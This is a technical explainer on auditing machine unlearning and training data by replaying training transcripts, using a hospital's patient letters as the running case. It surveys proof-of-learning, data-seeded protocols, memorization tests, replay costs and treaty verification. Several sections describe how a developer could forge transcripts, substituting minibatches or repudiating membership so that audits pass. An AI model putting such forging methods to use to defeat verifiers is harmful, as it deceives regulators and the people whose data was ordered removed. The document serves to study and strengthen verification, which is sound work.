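The hospital's developer, unlike a thief, has the complete record of the run that used the patient letters. It can start from that record and change only the entries that mention the letters, so it does not need to find a path to the final weights that takes little compute. The failed attempts by Fang and colleagues to reach a stolen model from unrelated starting weights therefore give the regulator little reassurance.

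The resources a forgery requires are also a weaker deterrent. Like Jia and colleagues, Chang and colleagues consider only forgers who use fewer resources than honest training would. They concede that a forger with unlimited resources could search through possible records until one ended at the target model, though they argue that such a forger would gain more from honest training. But the developer may want to keep what its model learned from the letters, which honest retraining would not preserve, so it could rationally put more resources into a forgery than into retraining.

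Checking segments drawn at random after the developer commits to the transcript works if much of it is invented, but is likely to miss a few altered segments. A relative tolerance may be too loose to catch small changes to the data. Suppose a minibatch of 128 examples included a letter, and the developer recorded a different document in its place. With plain SGD, the update changes by 1/128 of the difference between the two examples' gradients. Even if that difference were ten times as long as the minibatch's average gradient, the update would change by only about 8%. The verifier would accept this with α = 1 or even α = 0.1. An exact replay would expose the change unless the substitute produced the same update.

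The test by Chang and colleagues would not help much either, because it is for deciding between rival claimants and the hospital's developer has no rival. The letters are also real data of the same general kind as the retain set, so training on them would produce checkpoints that look like those from an honest run.

Early commitment does not help if the developer alters the transcript before committing to it. If the altered version replays within the tolerance, the same weights have two acceptable histories, one with the letters and one without. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes this contradiction. A verifier that sees only the altered transcript would conclude that the developer never used the letters.

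## Can a transcript prove which data a model was trained on?

A transcript altered to list minibatches that weren't used can still replay correctly if those minibatches would have produced the same weights. This matters little for proof-of-learning, which only has to show that someone did the computation. Choi and colleagues call proving which data was used strictly harder. A verifier that knows the exact dataset can work out how much computation the training took, but cannot work out the dataset from the amount of computation. A proof of the data also has to withstand forgers willing to use more computation than honest training takes.

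### One set of weights with two histories

Consider a model that learns an average. It has a single weight w, and its loss on an example x is half the squared error, ½(w − x)², so the gradient is w − x. The minibatches {1, 3} and {2, 2} then have the same average gradient:

{1, 3}: ½ · [(w − 1) + (w − 3)] = w − 2

{2, 2}: ½ · [(w − 2) + (w − 2)] = w − 2

The minibatches {1, 3} and {2, 2} give the same gradient at every value of w. If training starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, the weight moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, whichever minibatch the developer uses. Suppose the 3 belongs to the forget set. The developer can train on {1, 3} and record {2, 2}, and every checkpoint will replay with zero error. A verifier cannot tell the two histories apart from the weights, even with every checkpoint.

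A real network has thousands or billions of weights, and a substitute minibatch has to match the gradient for all of them. Researchers disagree about how closely real examples can match it.

### Unlearning as a procedure

Before 2021, researchers usually counted approximate unlearning as successful if it produced weights that training without the forget set could also have produced. Thudi and colleagues point out that in cases like {1, 3} and {2, 2}, the original model already meets this definition. They reject the definition because a developer could leave the model unchanged and claim success.

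They compare the model to a castle built from borrowed Lego blocks. If two friends lent identical blocks and one wants hers back, the builder could return the other friend's spare block and leave the castle intact. Similarly, in the hospital case, if another clinic had lawfully supplied an exact copy of one of the letters, it would be unclear what the developer had to change.

One might ask the developer for a transcript of retraining in which the forget set never appears. Thudi and colleagues call this "proof-of-unlearning" and describe it only to show why it fails. The developer can keep the checkpoints of the original run and replace only the minibatches that contained the forget set. They say that a dataset D′ forges a dataset D if, for any run on D, the developer can find minibatches from D′ such that at every step

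distance(Wₜ₊₁, update of Wₜ using the minibatch from D′) ≤ ε

where ε is the verifier's tolerance.

Averaging makes such substitutes easier to find. The average update from b randomly drawn examples tends towards the mean update over all possible examples. If σ² is the total variance of the update from a single example, then

Probability that a minibatch's update is at least ε from the mean ≤ σ² / (b · ε²)

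Larger minibatches produce increasingly similar updates because those updates tend to fall closer to the mean, and two updates within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other. Thudi and colleagues prove that for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that can be forged from a completely separate dataset. The proof assumes that the developer can choose the minibatch size and draw new examples without limit, which no real developer can do, and it does not identify the datasets. It still rules out a general definition of unlearning based only on weights or checkpoints.

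This is why Thudi and colleagues want unlearning to be defined and audited as a procedure. Certified unlearning methods need the same auditing, because their mathematical guarantee about the resulting model means little if the developer ran something else.

They doubt that simple rules about transcripts would be enough. If a regulator forbids changes to an existing transcript, the developer can write a new one, and a rule that a developer may train only once would be hard to enforce. Verifiable computation could establish which examples went into each step, but a developer could still use what it knew from the old run to select examples that imitate the forget set. They therefore think an audit may also need restrictions on where the data came from.

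### Forging with real images

Thudi and colleagues tested forging on LeNet-5, a small network with about 60,000 weights, trained on MNIST, which contains 60,000 images of handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a given image, they drew random minibatches from the remaining images and kept the one whose update was closest to the recorded update. With 1,000 images per minibatch, the distance was about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ when they drew from only 1,000 images in total. Larger minibatches reduced the distance by several orders of magnitude, while swapping individual images afterwards helped only slightly.

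The forger needs one gradient computation per candidate minibatch. If ten examples each appear in a different minibatch in each of three epochs, the forger has 30 minibatches to replace, and trying 200 candidates for each takes 6,000 gradient computations. *The Measure of Deception* (2025), a mathematical analysis of forging, notes that how the developer originally sampled the minibatches makes no difference, because the forger already knows exactly which examples ended up in each one.

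*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) extended the method to all the examples in a training set. Membership inference is an attack used to guess whether a model was trained on a particular example, often from how low the model's loss on it is. If someone used this attack to accuse a developer of training on a patient's letter, the developer could answer with a forged transcript that omits the letter, which Kong and colleagues call a proof of repudiation. They reuse forged minibatches for many examples, which by their account makes the method about a thousand times more efficient.

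Kong and colleagues report valid repudiations for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, using networks of about 1.5 million and 5.7 million weights respectively. They trained a second model on the forged minibatches and counted a repudiation as valid if that model stayed close to the original and membership inference attacks gave the same results for both. They did not compare the error at each step with the noise of an honest replay, so these figures do not show that the transcripts would survive a strict replay.

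Their standard of proof also suits a developer defending itself in court, where it only has to raise reasonable doubt. It can do this by showing that it could have obtained almost the same model without the letter. A regulator that has already ordered the removal could instead put the burden of proof on the developer, and showing that the model could have been trained without the letter would then not be enough.

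Kong and colleagues prove that forging fails for unusual examples when logistic regression, a simple classifier, is trained on one example at a time. If the disputed example is not a weighted sum of the other examples, none of them can reproduce its gradient. A developer could probably replace a routine appointment letter with another one, but a letter about a very rare disease would be harder to replace. Knowing the size of the original dataset also helps a verifier, because the forged dataset is smaller.

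### How closely a forgery has to match

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues at IBM Research and Trinity College Dublin argue in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that a forged update is a threat only if its error is no larger than that of an honest replay. Earlier work on forging had not compared the two errors. The team trained four networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights on tables, images and text. They replayed every step ten times and recorded the largest error, then forged minibatches from the same runs.

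| Number format | Largest error in honest replays | Error when forging the whole minibatch | Error when forging one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, depending on the network | at least 10,000 times larger | about 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| FP16 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁵ | at least 10,000 times larger | varied widely |
| BF16 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ | about 100 times larger | at its closest, about the same or 10 times larger |

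In FP32, this puts the error of a forged minibatch at 10⁻⁴ or more for the network with the least noise, and 10⁻² or more for the one with the most. A verifier that had measured its hardware noise would easily notice such a difference. The last column is more worrying for the hospital, because a minibatch would probably contain only one letter, and developers often train large models in BF16.

Whether a forger could hide one example depended on how well the model already fit it. An example with a small loss has a small gradient, so another example with a small gradient can replace it. Early in training, losses are larger and substitutes are harder to find. An example usually returns in every epoch, so the forger has to hide it at the difficult steps as well as the easy ones.

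The honest error also depends on the GPU, which complicates the comparison. For LeNet-5, it was about 10⁻⁸ when the same type of GPU did the training and the replay. It rose to 10⁻⁷ when one was done on an RTX 4090 and the other on a Tesla V100, and to 10⁻⁶ when those two GPUs used deterministic settings. A verifier that set its tolerance at 10⁻⁸ after testing its own RTX 4090 would reject an honest record from a V100. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, it would accept errors as large as those Thudi and colleagues reported for forging the same network. Suliman and colleagues found larger forging errors, but a verifier whose hardware differs from the trainer's still needs a looser tolerance to accept honest records.

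The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Thudi and colleagues had said that their forgeries might not pass every check and that a verifier might accept a check that stops all known attacks. They expected this to start an arms race between better forgeries and better checks.

A test on larger models gives replay some further support. *OVIG* altered the recorded inputs in 200 of 1,000 stretches of training, changing a single token for the language models BERT and Qwen3-4B and a tenth of the image for two image models. Replay with carefully measured tolerances found every altered stretch and rejected no honest one. But the substitutes were not selected to reproduce the original update, so they would be easier to catch than a determined forger's.

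Forging is also one of several ways to cheat an unlearning check. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, divide existing checks into two types and describe ways for a developer to pass both while the model keeps information about the forget set. One method replaces each forgotten example with its nearest neighbor of the same class. Suliman and colleagues found that this method produces errors similar to those of random search, so a strict replay should catch it too. Their results do not show whether it would fool checks that test only a model's outputs, which the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) classifies as behavioral.

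### What bitwise replay changes

If honest replays are bitwise reproducible, the verifier can reject any mismatch, so an approximate forgery fails. Suliman and colleagues measured zero error with deterministic settings and replay on the same type of GPU. Baluta and colleagues had earlier argued that verifiers should always require an exact match. According to Suliman and colleagues, they also proved that existing forging methods could not produce one in the runs that earlier papers had studied. Suliman and colleagues consider zero tolerance unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable. Training software that fixes the order of additions now weakens that objection, though it slows training.

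A forger would then need a different minibatch with exactly the same gradient. For an ordinary fully connected classifier, Suliman and colleagues prove that no such substitute exists if each minibatch contains one example. With b examples of d numbers each, and h units in the network's first hidden layer, infinitely many substitutes exist if

d · b > h · (d + b)

They constructed a substitute for 32 MNIST images and a network with 8 hidden units. At 784 pixels per image, the left side of the formula is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528. With 100 hidden units, the right side would be 81,600, and the formula would no longer guarantee a substitute. The method can also produce pixel values that no image file allows, which a verifier would reject. They suspect that finding valid substitutes is computationally infeasible but have not proved it. An exact duplicate in the retain set would be an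 exception, since swapping one copy for the other changes nothing.

Even a substitute with mathematically the same gradient could fail a bitwise check, because the GPU would be adding different numbers and might round them differently. The averaging model avoids this only because its numbers are so simple.

Bitwise replay would not catch a developer that retrained on the forged minibatches, as Kong and colleagues did, and delivered the resulting model. The transcript would be accurate, and every step would replay bit for bit. None of the minibatches would contain a letter, but the developer would have chosen them to imitate updates from minibatches that did. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, membership inference attacks usually gave the same answer about the omitted example for the new model as for the old one. These attacks make many mistakes, so this is only weak evidence that a trace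 of the example survived. Thudi and colleagues foresaw that such forgery would be a problem for verifiable computation. A verifier has to control how examples get into minibatches as well as check the arithmetic. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a cryptographic system for verifying unlearning, likewise treats a developer's control over random sampling as a route to forgery.

### A seed that depends on the dataset

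Choi and colleagues take away that control by deriving the random seed from the training data. They call any protocol that proves which data produced a model "Proof-of-Training-Data". In theirs, the developer hashes every example, joins the hashes together with a number r, and hashes the result:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

The developer can choose r, a 32-bit number, to run several experiments on the same data. Public random number generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The developer sets aside the examples at the end of this order as a validation set, which it never trains on. A verifier can repeat this calculation from the hashes without seeing the examples.

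Suppose the hospital's developer takes the transcript of its old run and replaces the letters with other documents. Changing the dataset changes the seed, which changes the required starting weights and the order of all the examples, so the old checkpoints no longer match. The developer also can't select minibatches to imitate the letters, because the dataset determines the order before training begins. It could try other values of r or add and remove documents, but each attempt would change the starting weights and the order again.

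The protocol still assumes, without proof, that a run from the new starting weights is unlikely to end at the old model. The averaging model breaks this assumption because it ends near the average wherever it starts, and Choi and colleagues note that linear models can do the same. They expect larger networks to be safer. Swapping hidden units, together with their connections, changes a network's weights but not its behavior. A large network therefore has an enormous number of equivalent versions, and a random start is unlikely to lead to any particular one. This argument works only if those versions are far apart, which Choi and colleagues leave to future work.

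### Testing for recent memorization

The seed fixes which examples should have been used in each segment. To find out whether the developer followed that order without replaying every segment, Choi and colleagues use the fact that language models briefly fit recently seen text better than other text. They measure how well a checkpoint W has memorized an example d as

M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on d

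and then calculate how much M changed during the segment. For example, if the average validation loss is 3.30 before the segment and 3.20 after it, while the loss on one document falls from 3.28 to 3.10, M rises from 0.02 to 0.10.

To test the data order, the verifier samples documents from the segment and counts how many have a larger rise than the median for the whole training set. With a random order, about half would be above the median. The probability of getting at least 65 out of 100 above it by chance is about 0.2%.

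The verifier can also estimate how much of the recorded data the developer left out. Omitted documents should look like validation documents, which the model has never seen. The verifier sets a low threshold for the rise in M, such as the one that 10% of validation documents fall below, and calculates

Largest plausible omitted share = (share of the segment's documents below the threshold) / (share of validation documents below it)

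If 2% of the segment's documents fall below that threshold, the developer probably omitted no more than 20% of them. This assumes it picked the omitted documents at random.

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's memorization of the data it saw between two consecutive checkpoints peaked at the second checkpoint and then faded. They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, which published the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in larger models. Near the end of training, it became faint in the model with 70 million weights but remained clear in the one with a billion.

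They then simulated several kinds of cheating with GPT-2.

| What the developer did | What the tests found |
|---|---|
| Joined two runs after the ninth checkpoint | A large jump in the weights, and no memory of the segments before it |
| Invented checkpoints on a straight line between the fifth checkpoint and a final one | No memorization of the recorded data at the invented checkpoints |
| Left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | Estimates that distinguished even small omissions from honest training |
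| Added 50% more web text, or 5% more data in the form of computer code | Nothing in the memorization test, but an unusually large change in the weights |

These tests take about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. For each segment, the verifier samples 1% of the data and computes four sets of losses: on the segment's documents before and after training, and on validation documents and random training documents after it. Computing a loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓. This excludes replaying any segments that look suspicious, and a few random ones that the verifier replays to learn how far the weights normally move.

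### A few letters among billions of tokens

Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot detect modest data additions in a few segments, and so cannot yet catch copyright violations or planted backdoors. The verifier cannot test for memorization of documents it does not know about, and a few extra documents hardly change how far the weights move. Small direct edits to the weights can also go unnoticed. A developer might hide a larger addition by secretly lowering the learning rate. The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data are not available in time to determine the seed.

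The hospital's developer could exploit the first of these gaps by retraining with the correct seed and secretly adding the letters to a few minibatches. The seed prevents the developer from rewriting an old run but doesn't stop them from lying about a new one. The model would still show the usual memorization of every recorded document.

However, the regulator may have the hospital's letters, which the verifier in this protocol lacks. It could measure the model's loss on them at every checkpoint and compare it with the loss on similar letters that the developer never had. If memorization of the hospital's letters suddenly rose after one segment, the regulator would know which segment to replay. A single letter might give too weak a signal, since each segment in the GPT-2 experiment contained about 490 million tokens, but the regulator could combine the results for hundreds of letters. Choi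 and colleagues list detecting a particular example among a verifier's possible aims, but the cheating they simulated involved at least 5% of a segment's data.

If memorization did not rise, that would not prove that the letters were absent. *Training Witnesses* observes that statistical methods can usually show only that a developer used certain data. It claims to also provide evidence that data were not used, by combining checks of random samples with a compact summary of the data that speeds up verification. The guarantee is probabilistic and gets stronger as the verifier takes more samples.

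## What would replay cost for a frontier-scale model?

A verifier can strengthen the check by replaying more segments of the training run, but for the largest models even one segment takes a lot of computation. For a run as large as the largest that outsiders had estimated by late 2025, replaying 29 segments would take computation on the scale of GPT-4's entire training. An unlearning run on the same model could be short enough to replay completely within hours, but that replay would not check the earlier training.

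### A model with a trillion parameters

Suppose the hospital's developer trained a model with one trillion parameters, as AI companies usually call the weights. The example rests on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 trillion, all active for every token |
| Size of a checkpoint | 14 bytes per parameter |
| Training computation | 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Transcript | 1,000 segments of equal length |
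| Developer's chips | 100,000 NVIDIA H100s, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second |
| Share of that speed reached in practice | 40% |
| Prices | $2 per chip-hour; $20 per terabyte stored for a month |

The 14 bytes consist of 2 for the 16-bit weight used in calculations, 4 for a more precise master copy, and 4 for each of Adam's two running averages. The figure of 5 × 10²⁶ operations is the largest estimate that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, had published for any model as of September 2025, and later runs may be larger.

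One checkpoint: 10¹² × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes

All checkpoints: 1,000 × 14 terabytes = 14 petabytes

Replay of 29 segments: 29/1,000 × 5 × 10²⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations

With 29 random draws, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a developer that invented a tenth of the segments. The draws take 2.9% of the training computation. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of GPT-4's training is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Even a single segment, at 5 × 10²³, exceeds the 3.14 × 10²³ that Shavit lists for all of GPT-3's training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*

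The developer's 100,000 chips would finish the training in about 145 days. A verifier with 10,000 of the same chips would need 42 days to replay the 29 segments, and one with 1,000 chips would need 420 days. At the assumed price, the replay would cost about $20 million, compared with almost $700 million for the training. A public body could not afford to replay every run in full. Choi and colleagues note that a government doing so would spend as much on computation as all AI developers combined.

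### Longer or shorter segments

The developer can reduce the compute each replay takes by saving checkpoints more often, but it then has to store more of them. The table keeps the number of draws at 29.

| Segments in the run | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between checkpoints | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |
| Storage | 1.4 petabytes | 14 petabytes | 140 petabytes |
| Share of the training replayed | 29% | 2.9% | 0.29% |
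| Cost of the replay | $201 million | $20 million | $2 million |
| Cost of storage for a year | $0.3 million | $3.4 million | $34 million |

At these prices and with a year of storage, the total cost is lowest at around 2,400 segments, where replay and storage each cost about $8 million. The developer also loses some training time whenever it pauses to save a checkpoint. But shorter segments give hardware noise less time to build up, so the verifier can use a tighter tolerance.

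With shorter segments, the same number of draws is less likely to include one particular altered segment. For 29 draws, the chance falls from 2.9% with 1,000 segments to 0.29% with 10,000. The verifier could use the computation it saves to make more draws. Replaying 290 of 10,000 segments takes the same 2.9% of the training computation as replaying 29 of 1,000, and has about a 95% chance of catching a developer that invented only 1% of the run.

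Storage is easier to reduce. The 16-bit weights are rounded versions of the master copy, so the developer can leave them out and save 2 of the 14 bytes per parameter. The developer can save more if the segments to be checked are drawn during the run, as in one version of the protocol by Nguyen and colleagues. If each segment has a 2.9% chance of being drawn, the developer needs to keep only the checkpoints at the start and end of about 29 segments. Those 58 checkpoints take up about 0.8 petabytes. However, nobody could then check an unselected segment that came under suspicion later, for example after a tip from an employee.

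### A cluster like the developer's

It takes at least 175 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold one 14-terabyte checkpoint, and the gradients and intermediate results require additional memory. A small auditing firm would have to rent a cluster to replay even a single step.

The verifier does not need all 100,000 chips, though. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that it could build replicas of individual pods, which are groups of chips that work as a unit. If the developer trained with 100 copies of the model, each on a pod of 1,000 chips, a verifier with one pod could compute the copies' gradients one after another and add them in the recorded order. A segment that took the developer 3.5 hours would take the verifier about two weeks and use the same total chip time. Several pods could replay different segments at once.

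For this to work, the archived software has to add numbers in the original order even when it runs on fewer chips, and the transcript has to include how the developer divided the model and the data among chips. Mixture-of-experts models need a further precaution because the other inputs in a batch can affect the result. Such a model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and a token may go elsewhere if one of them is busy. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend replaying whole batches when checking these models' outputs.

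A verifier that buys the same chips as the developer also has to consider whether someone has tampered with the chips' design. It could avoid relying on the chips by imitating them in software, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would cost around 10,000 times as much as using the chip, so it is practical only for very small checks. The verifier could instead ask the developer to convert its code for a different type of chip and compare the results.

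Shavit would shift some of the work back to the developer. The verifier could ask for extra checkpoints within a sampled segment, each with a lower loss than the one before, and the developer would recompute them in its own data center. A developer that had invented the segment might be unable to produce convincing checkpoints. A neutral cluster would still have to check the developer's results, but it might not need to be equipped for large-scale training. The verifier could also narrow down which segments to replay by running tests that need little computation on every segment, such as the memorization tests that take about 1.3% of the training computation.

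### Access to secret data and weights

To replay even one late segment, the verifier needs that segment's training data and a checkpoint that is almost the finished model. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the example run covers about 83 trillion tokens, and 29 segments contain about 2.4 trillion of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls needing access to code a major downside of replay. It says that in some futures governments would probably guard such information as closely as the location of nuclear weapons.

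The usual answer is Shavit's trusted cluster. In the version that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies, secures and operates the machines. The developer controls the room around them, and can block radio signals, check that nobody leaves with a storage device, and limit how much information comes out. The verifier might learn only whether the replay matched. The MIRI report warns that such a facility could need new hardware or very strict security before both sides would accept it.

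An erasure order makes storage harder to justify. The full transcript of the original run includes the patient letters and up to 1,000 checkpoints, many of which the letters influenced. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that storing sensitive data for verification may conflict with data protection rules. One of their suggestions, that the data's owners could store it and supply it when a verifier asks, fits the hospital case well. The developer would keep only hashes of the letters, and the hospital would bring the letters to the trusted cluster if a replay needed them. The developer would still hold the old checkpoints, and the regulator would have to decide how long their value as evidence outweighs the risk of keeping them.

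### Faults, restarts and data that arise during the run

When a chip fails during a long run, the developer usually restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the lost steps, perhaps with a different set of chips. The transcript has to record every restart and every change in how the chips shared the work, because otherwise an honestly reported segment may not match the original when replayed.

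A fault that changes a number without stopping the run is harder to deal with. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors, one that found up to about one error per billion device-hours and another that found up to about thirty. If each chip counts as one device, the example run's 347 million chip-hours would contain between 0.3 and 10 such errors, and the 29 replayed segments would contain at most about 0.3. These estimates leave out errors from defective chips, cables and software. Error-correcting memory would remove many of the errors, and the verifier can repeat a failed replay to rule out a fault in its own machines.

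If the mismatch remains, the verifier cannot tell from the numbers whether a malfunction or cheating caused it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) worries that a cheat could pass off a detected mismatch as a malfunction, while a verifier that treated every malfunction as cheating would soon wreck an agreement. Cankaya proposes measuring the usual false alarms in advance and agreeing on a procedure in which each stage of an investigation discloses more. In the hospital case, the next stage could be to replay the neighboring segments and check the developer's maintenance records.

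In reinforcement learning, the developer can store the outputs that the model trains on, and the verifier can then treat them like any other training text. This keeps the compute needed for replay low, but it doesn't show that the model produced the stored outputs. A developer could insert passages from the patient letters and record them as outputs. To check for this, the verifier could use the recorded weights and seeds to regenerate the outputs for a random sample of prompts, much as Baker and colleagues propose for checking a deployed model. If the model used a search engine or another outside program during training, the developer also has to store the results it returned, because the same query may return different results later. Storing text costs little. For deployed models, Baker and colleagues estimate that it adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of generating the outputs.

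### Replaying an unlearning run in full

Approximate unlearning may need relatively few steps. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 steps with a million tokens in each minibatch, or a billion tokens in all:

6 operations × 10¹² parameters × 10⁹ tokens = 6 × 10²¹ operations

This length is an assumption, and some methods need extra computation for each token, for example to compare the model with its earlier version.

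| | Original training | Unlearning run |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in the run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Share replayed | 2.9% | 100% |
| Operations replayed | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Time on 1,000 chips | 420 days | about 4 hours |
| Cost of the replay | $20 million | about $8,000 |
| Checkpoints | 1,000 (14 petabytes) | 11, one every 100 steps (154 terabytes) |
| Chance of replaying one particular altered segment | 2.9% | 100% |

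Replaying the 29 segments of the original training takes about 2,400 times as much computation as replaying the whole unlearning run. The unlearning run would have to reach about 2.4 trillion tokens to need as much computation to replay. The verifier still needs a cluster that can hold the model, but only for an afternoon.

Exact arithmetic also becomes practical for a short run. Few developers would accept the slowdown of OPEN-1B's method for a run of 145 days, but it would lengthen a four-hour run only to about a day. The verifier could then reject any mismatch. It would need only the starting checkpoint, the data and a hash of the final checkpoint, so the developer could skip the intermediate checkpoints.

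Even a complete, exact replay would not show how the starting checkpoint was produced. The developer could have trained it further on the letters beforehand, so that the same unlearning steps would remove less of their influence.

The regulator can rule out that kind of preparation after the order by demanding, on the day it issues the order, a hash of the model already in use. Comparing that hash with the starting checkpoint takes minutes. But only the transcript of the original run, if the developer kept one, can show the model's history before that day. Checking that transcript requires the $20 million replay, which would probably still miss a few altered minibatches.

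### Proposals for regulation and treaties

Shavit was the first to propose replay as a way to enforce rules on large training runs, both within a country and between countries. In his design, chips occasionally save a hash of the weights in their memory. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer must produce a transcript that leads to the weights behind each hash. The hashes give the verifier a reference point that the developer did not choose. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. In the example, replaying 29 segments and storing the data for a year together cost about 3.4% as much as training.

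The MIRI report applies partial replay to an agreement that bans large training runs. Data center operators would keep a register of what their chips did, and a mutually trusted data center would re-run some of the entries. As an alternative that needs no access to code, the report considers limiting the speed of connections between small groups of chips so that the groups cannot train a large model together.

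Baker and colleagues treat replay as one part of a system with six largely independent layers, which also include power meters, whistleblower programs and intelligence work. With replay alone, a developer could use hidden computing power to produce a forgery. The meters would help show whether the declared work accounts for nearly everything the chips did, which would leave little computing power for a forgery. Baker and colleagues say that checks from outside the chip are suitable when a small share of undeclared computation is not a major concern. That may be acceptable for a treaty on large training runs, but training on a few patient letters would take far too little computation for these checks to detect.

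More recent proposals focus on collecting evidence that a replay could use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that hashes all data entering and leaving a data center. A verifier could later demand the data behind a hash and check it in a separate facility. Cankaya and colleagues leave the replay itself to others. In his system overview, a working draft for MIRI, Cankaya combines such devices with recomputing random samples on machines from both sides. He wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

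Most of these are still only designs. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. Recomputation was still a research topic in May 2026, when it was among the methods that more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), hosted by the AI safety organizations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. No replay of a frontier-scale run appears to have been published, although developers may have checked their own runs privately. The example model has more than 140 times as many parameters as the fine-tuned language model Xia and colleagues used to test their audit.

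## Can retraining without the data be audited by replay?

A short unlearning run is easy to replay, but the patient letters may already have influenced the checkpoint it starts from. Exact unlearning avoids this problem by retraining without them. Retraining the trillion-parameter example from random weights would cost almost $700 million for each order, so researchers have looked for ways to retrain only the part of the model, or of the run, that the data affected. A verifier can audit such retraining by replay if they also check the list of data, the starting checkpoint and the delivered weights. A successful audit would establish that the listed letters played no part in producing the weights, although the model might still contain the information that was in them.

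### Separate models for separate data

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed the best-known method, SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training). The developer splits the dataset into shards and trains a separate model on each, without sharing updates between models. To classify an image, the developer runs it through all the models and takes a majority vote. Each training example can influence only the model trained on its shard, so removing the example means retraining only that model. With 20 equal shards, that model uses 5% of the data.

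Several removals usually affect several shards. If K removals fall at random among S equal shards, a given shard escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/S)ᴷ, so

Expected number of shards to retrain = S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ)

| Random removals | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time at around three removals per shard. An order to remove 300 scattered patient letters would almost certainly affect all 20 shards. If the developer had kept the hospital's data together in one shard, the same order would affect only that shard. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a similar idea, grouping data by how likely its owners were to withdraw it. This reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%.

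Slicing reduces the retraining needed within a shard. The developer divides the shard into slices and trains on the first, then on the first two together, and so on, saving a checkpoint before adding each slice. With four slices and equal numbers of epochs at each stage, the stages take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of computation, or 10 in total. The developer repeats only the last 4 units if the removed example is in the last slice, but all 10 if it is in the first. The average over the four slices is 7.5 units. With R slices, the expected share of computation repeated is 2/3 + 1/(3R), so slicing makes retraining after one removal at most 1.5 times as fast on average, however many slices there are.

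Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. The third column below applies the formula to the shards alone.

| Dataset | Removals | Expected speed-up from shards alone | Reported speed-up | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 3.0 times | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| SVHN (images of house numbers) | 18 | 1.7 times | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
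| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 categories) | 39 | 1.2 times | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The small speed-up on ImageNet is mostly due to the number of removals. Accuracy fell because each of the 20 models was trained on only about 64 photos per category, compared with roughly 3,000 for SVHN. For ImageNet, an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the top five guesses. The loss was much smaller when all the models started from one already trained on other images. With that starting model and ten shards, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about 4 points, or by less than 1 point when counting the top five guesses. But SISA cannot remove anything from the shared starting model, so its training data must not include anything the developer may later have to remove.

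A vote among 20 complete language models would take 20 times the computation for every answer, so later work mostly applies the idea to fine-tuning. *Unified Parameter-Efficient Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes methods that split the fine-tuning data into shards and retrain only the weights that techniques such as LoRA add. In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), the developer trains different layers on different slices of data and switches off the affected layers when it receives a removal request. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, also mentions FairSISA, which corrects biased predictions afterwards while keeping the benefits for unlearning. None of these methods would help if the letters were already in the base model's training data.

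### Restarting from an earlier checkpoint

A developer with a single model can go back to the last checkpoint before the data entered training and continue without the data. In the trillion-parameter example, if the first letter appears in segment 901 of 1,000, the developer must retrain 100 segments, which costs about $70 million. The audit is also easier than for the whole run, because a verifier that draws 29 of the 100 segments has a 29% chance of including any particular altered one, compared with 2.9% for the full run.

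The saving depends on all the data arriving late. Suppose m examples fall at random positions in a run that uses each example once. Even if the developer has a checkpoint just before the first of them, it has to repeat an expected share of about

m / (m + 1)

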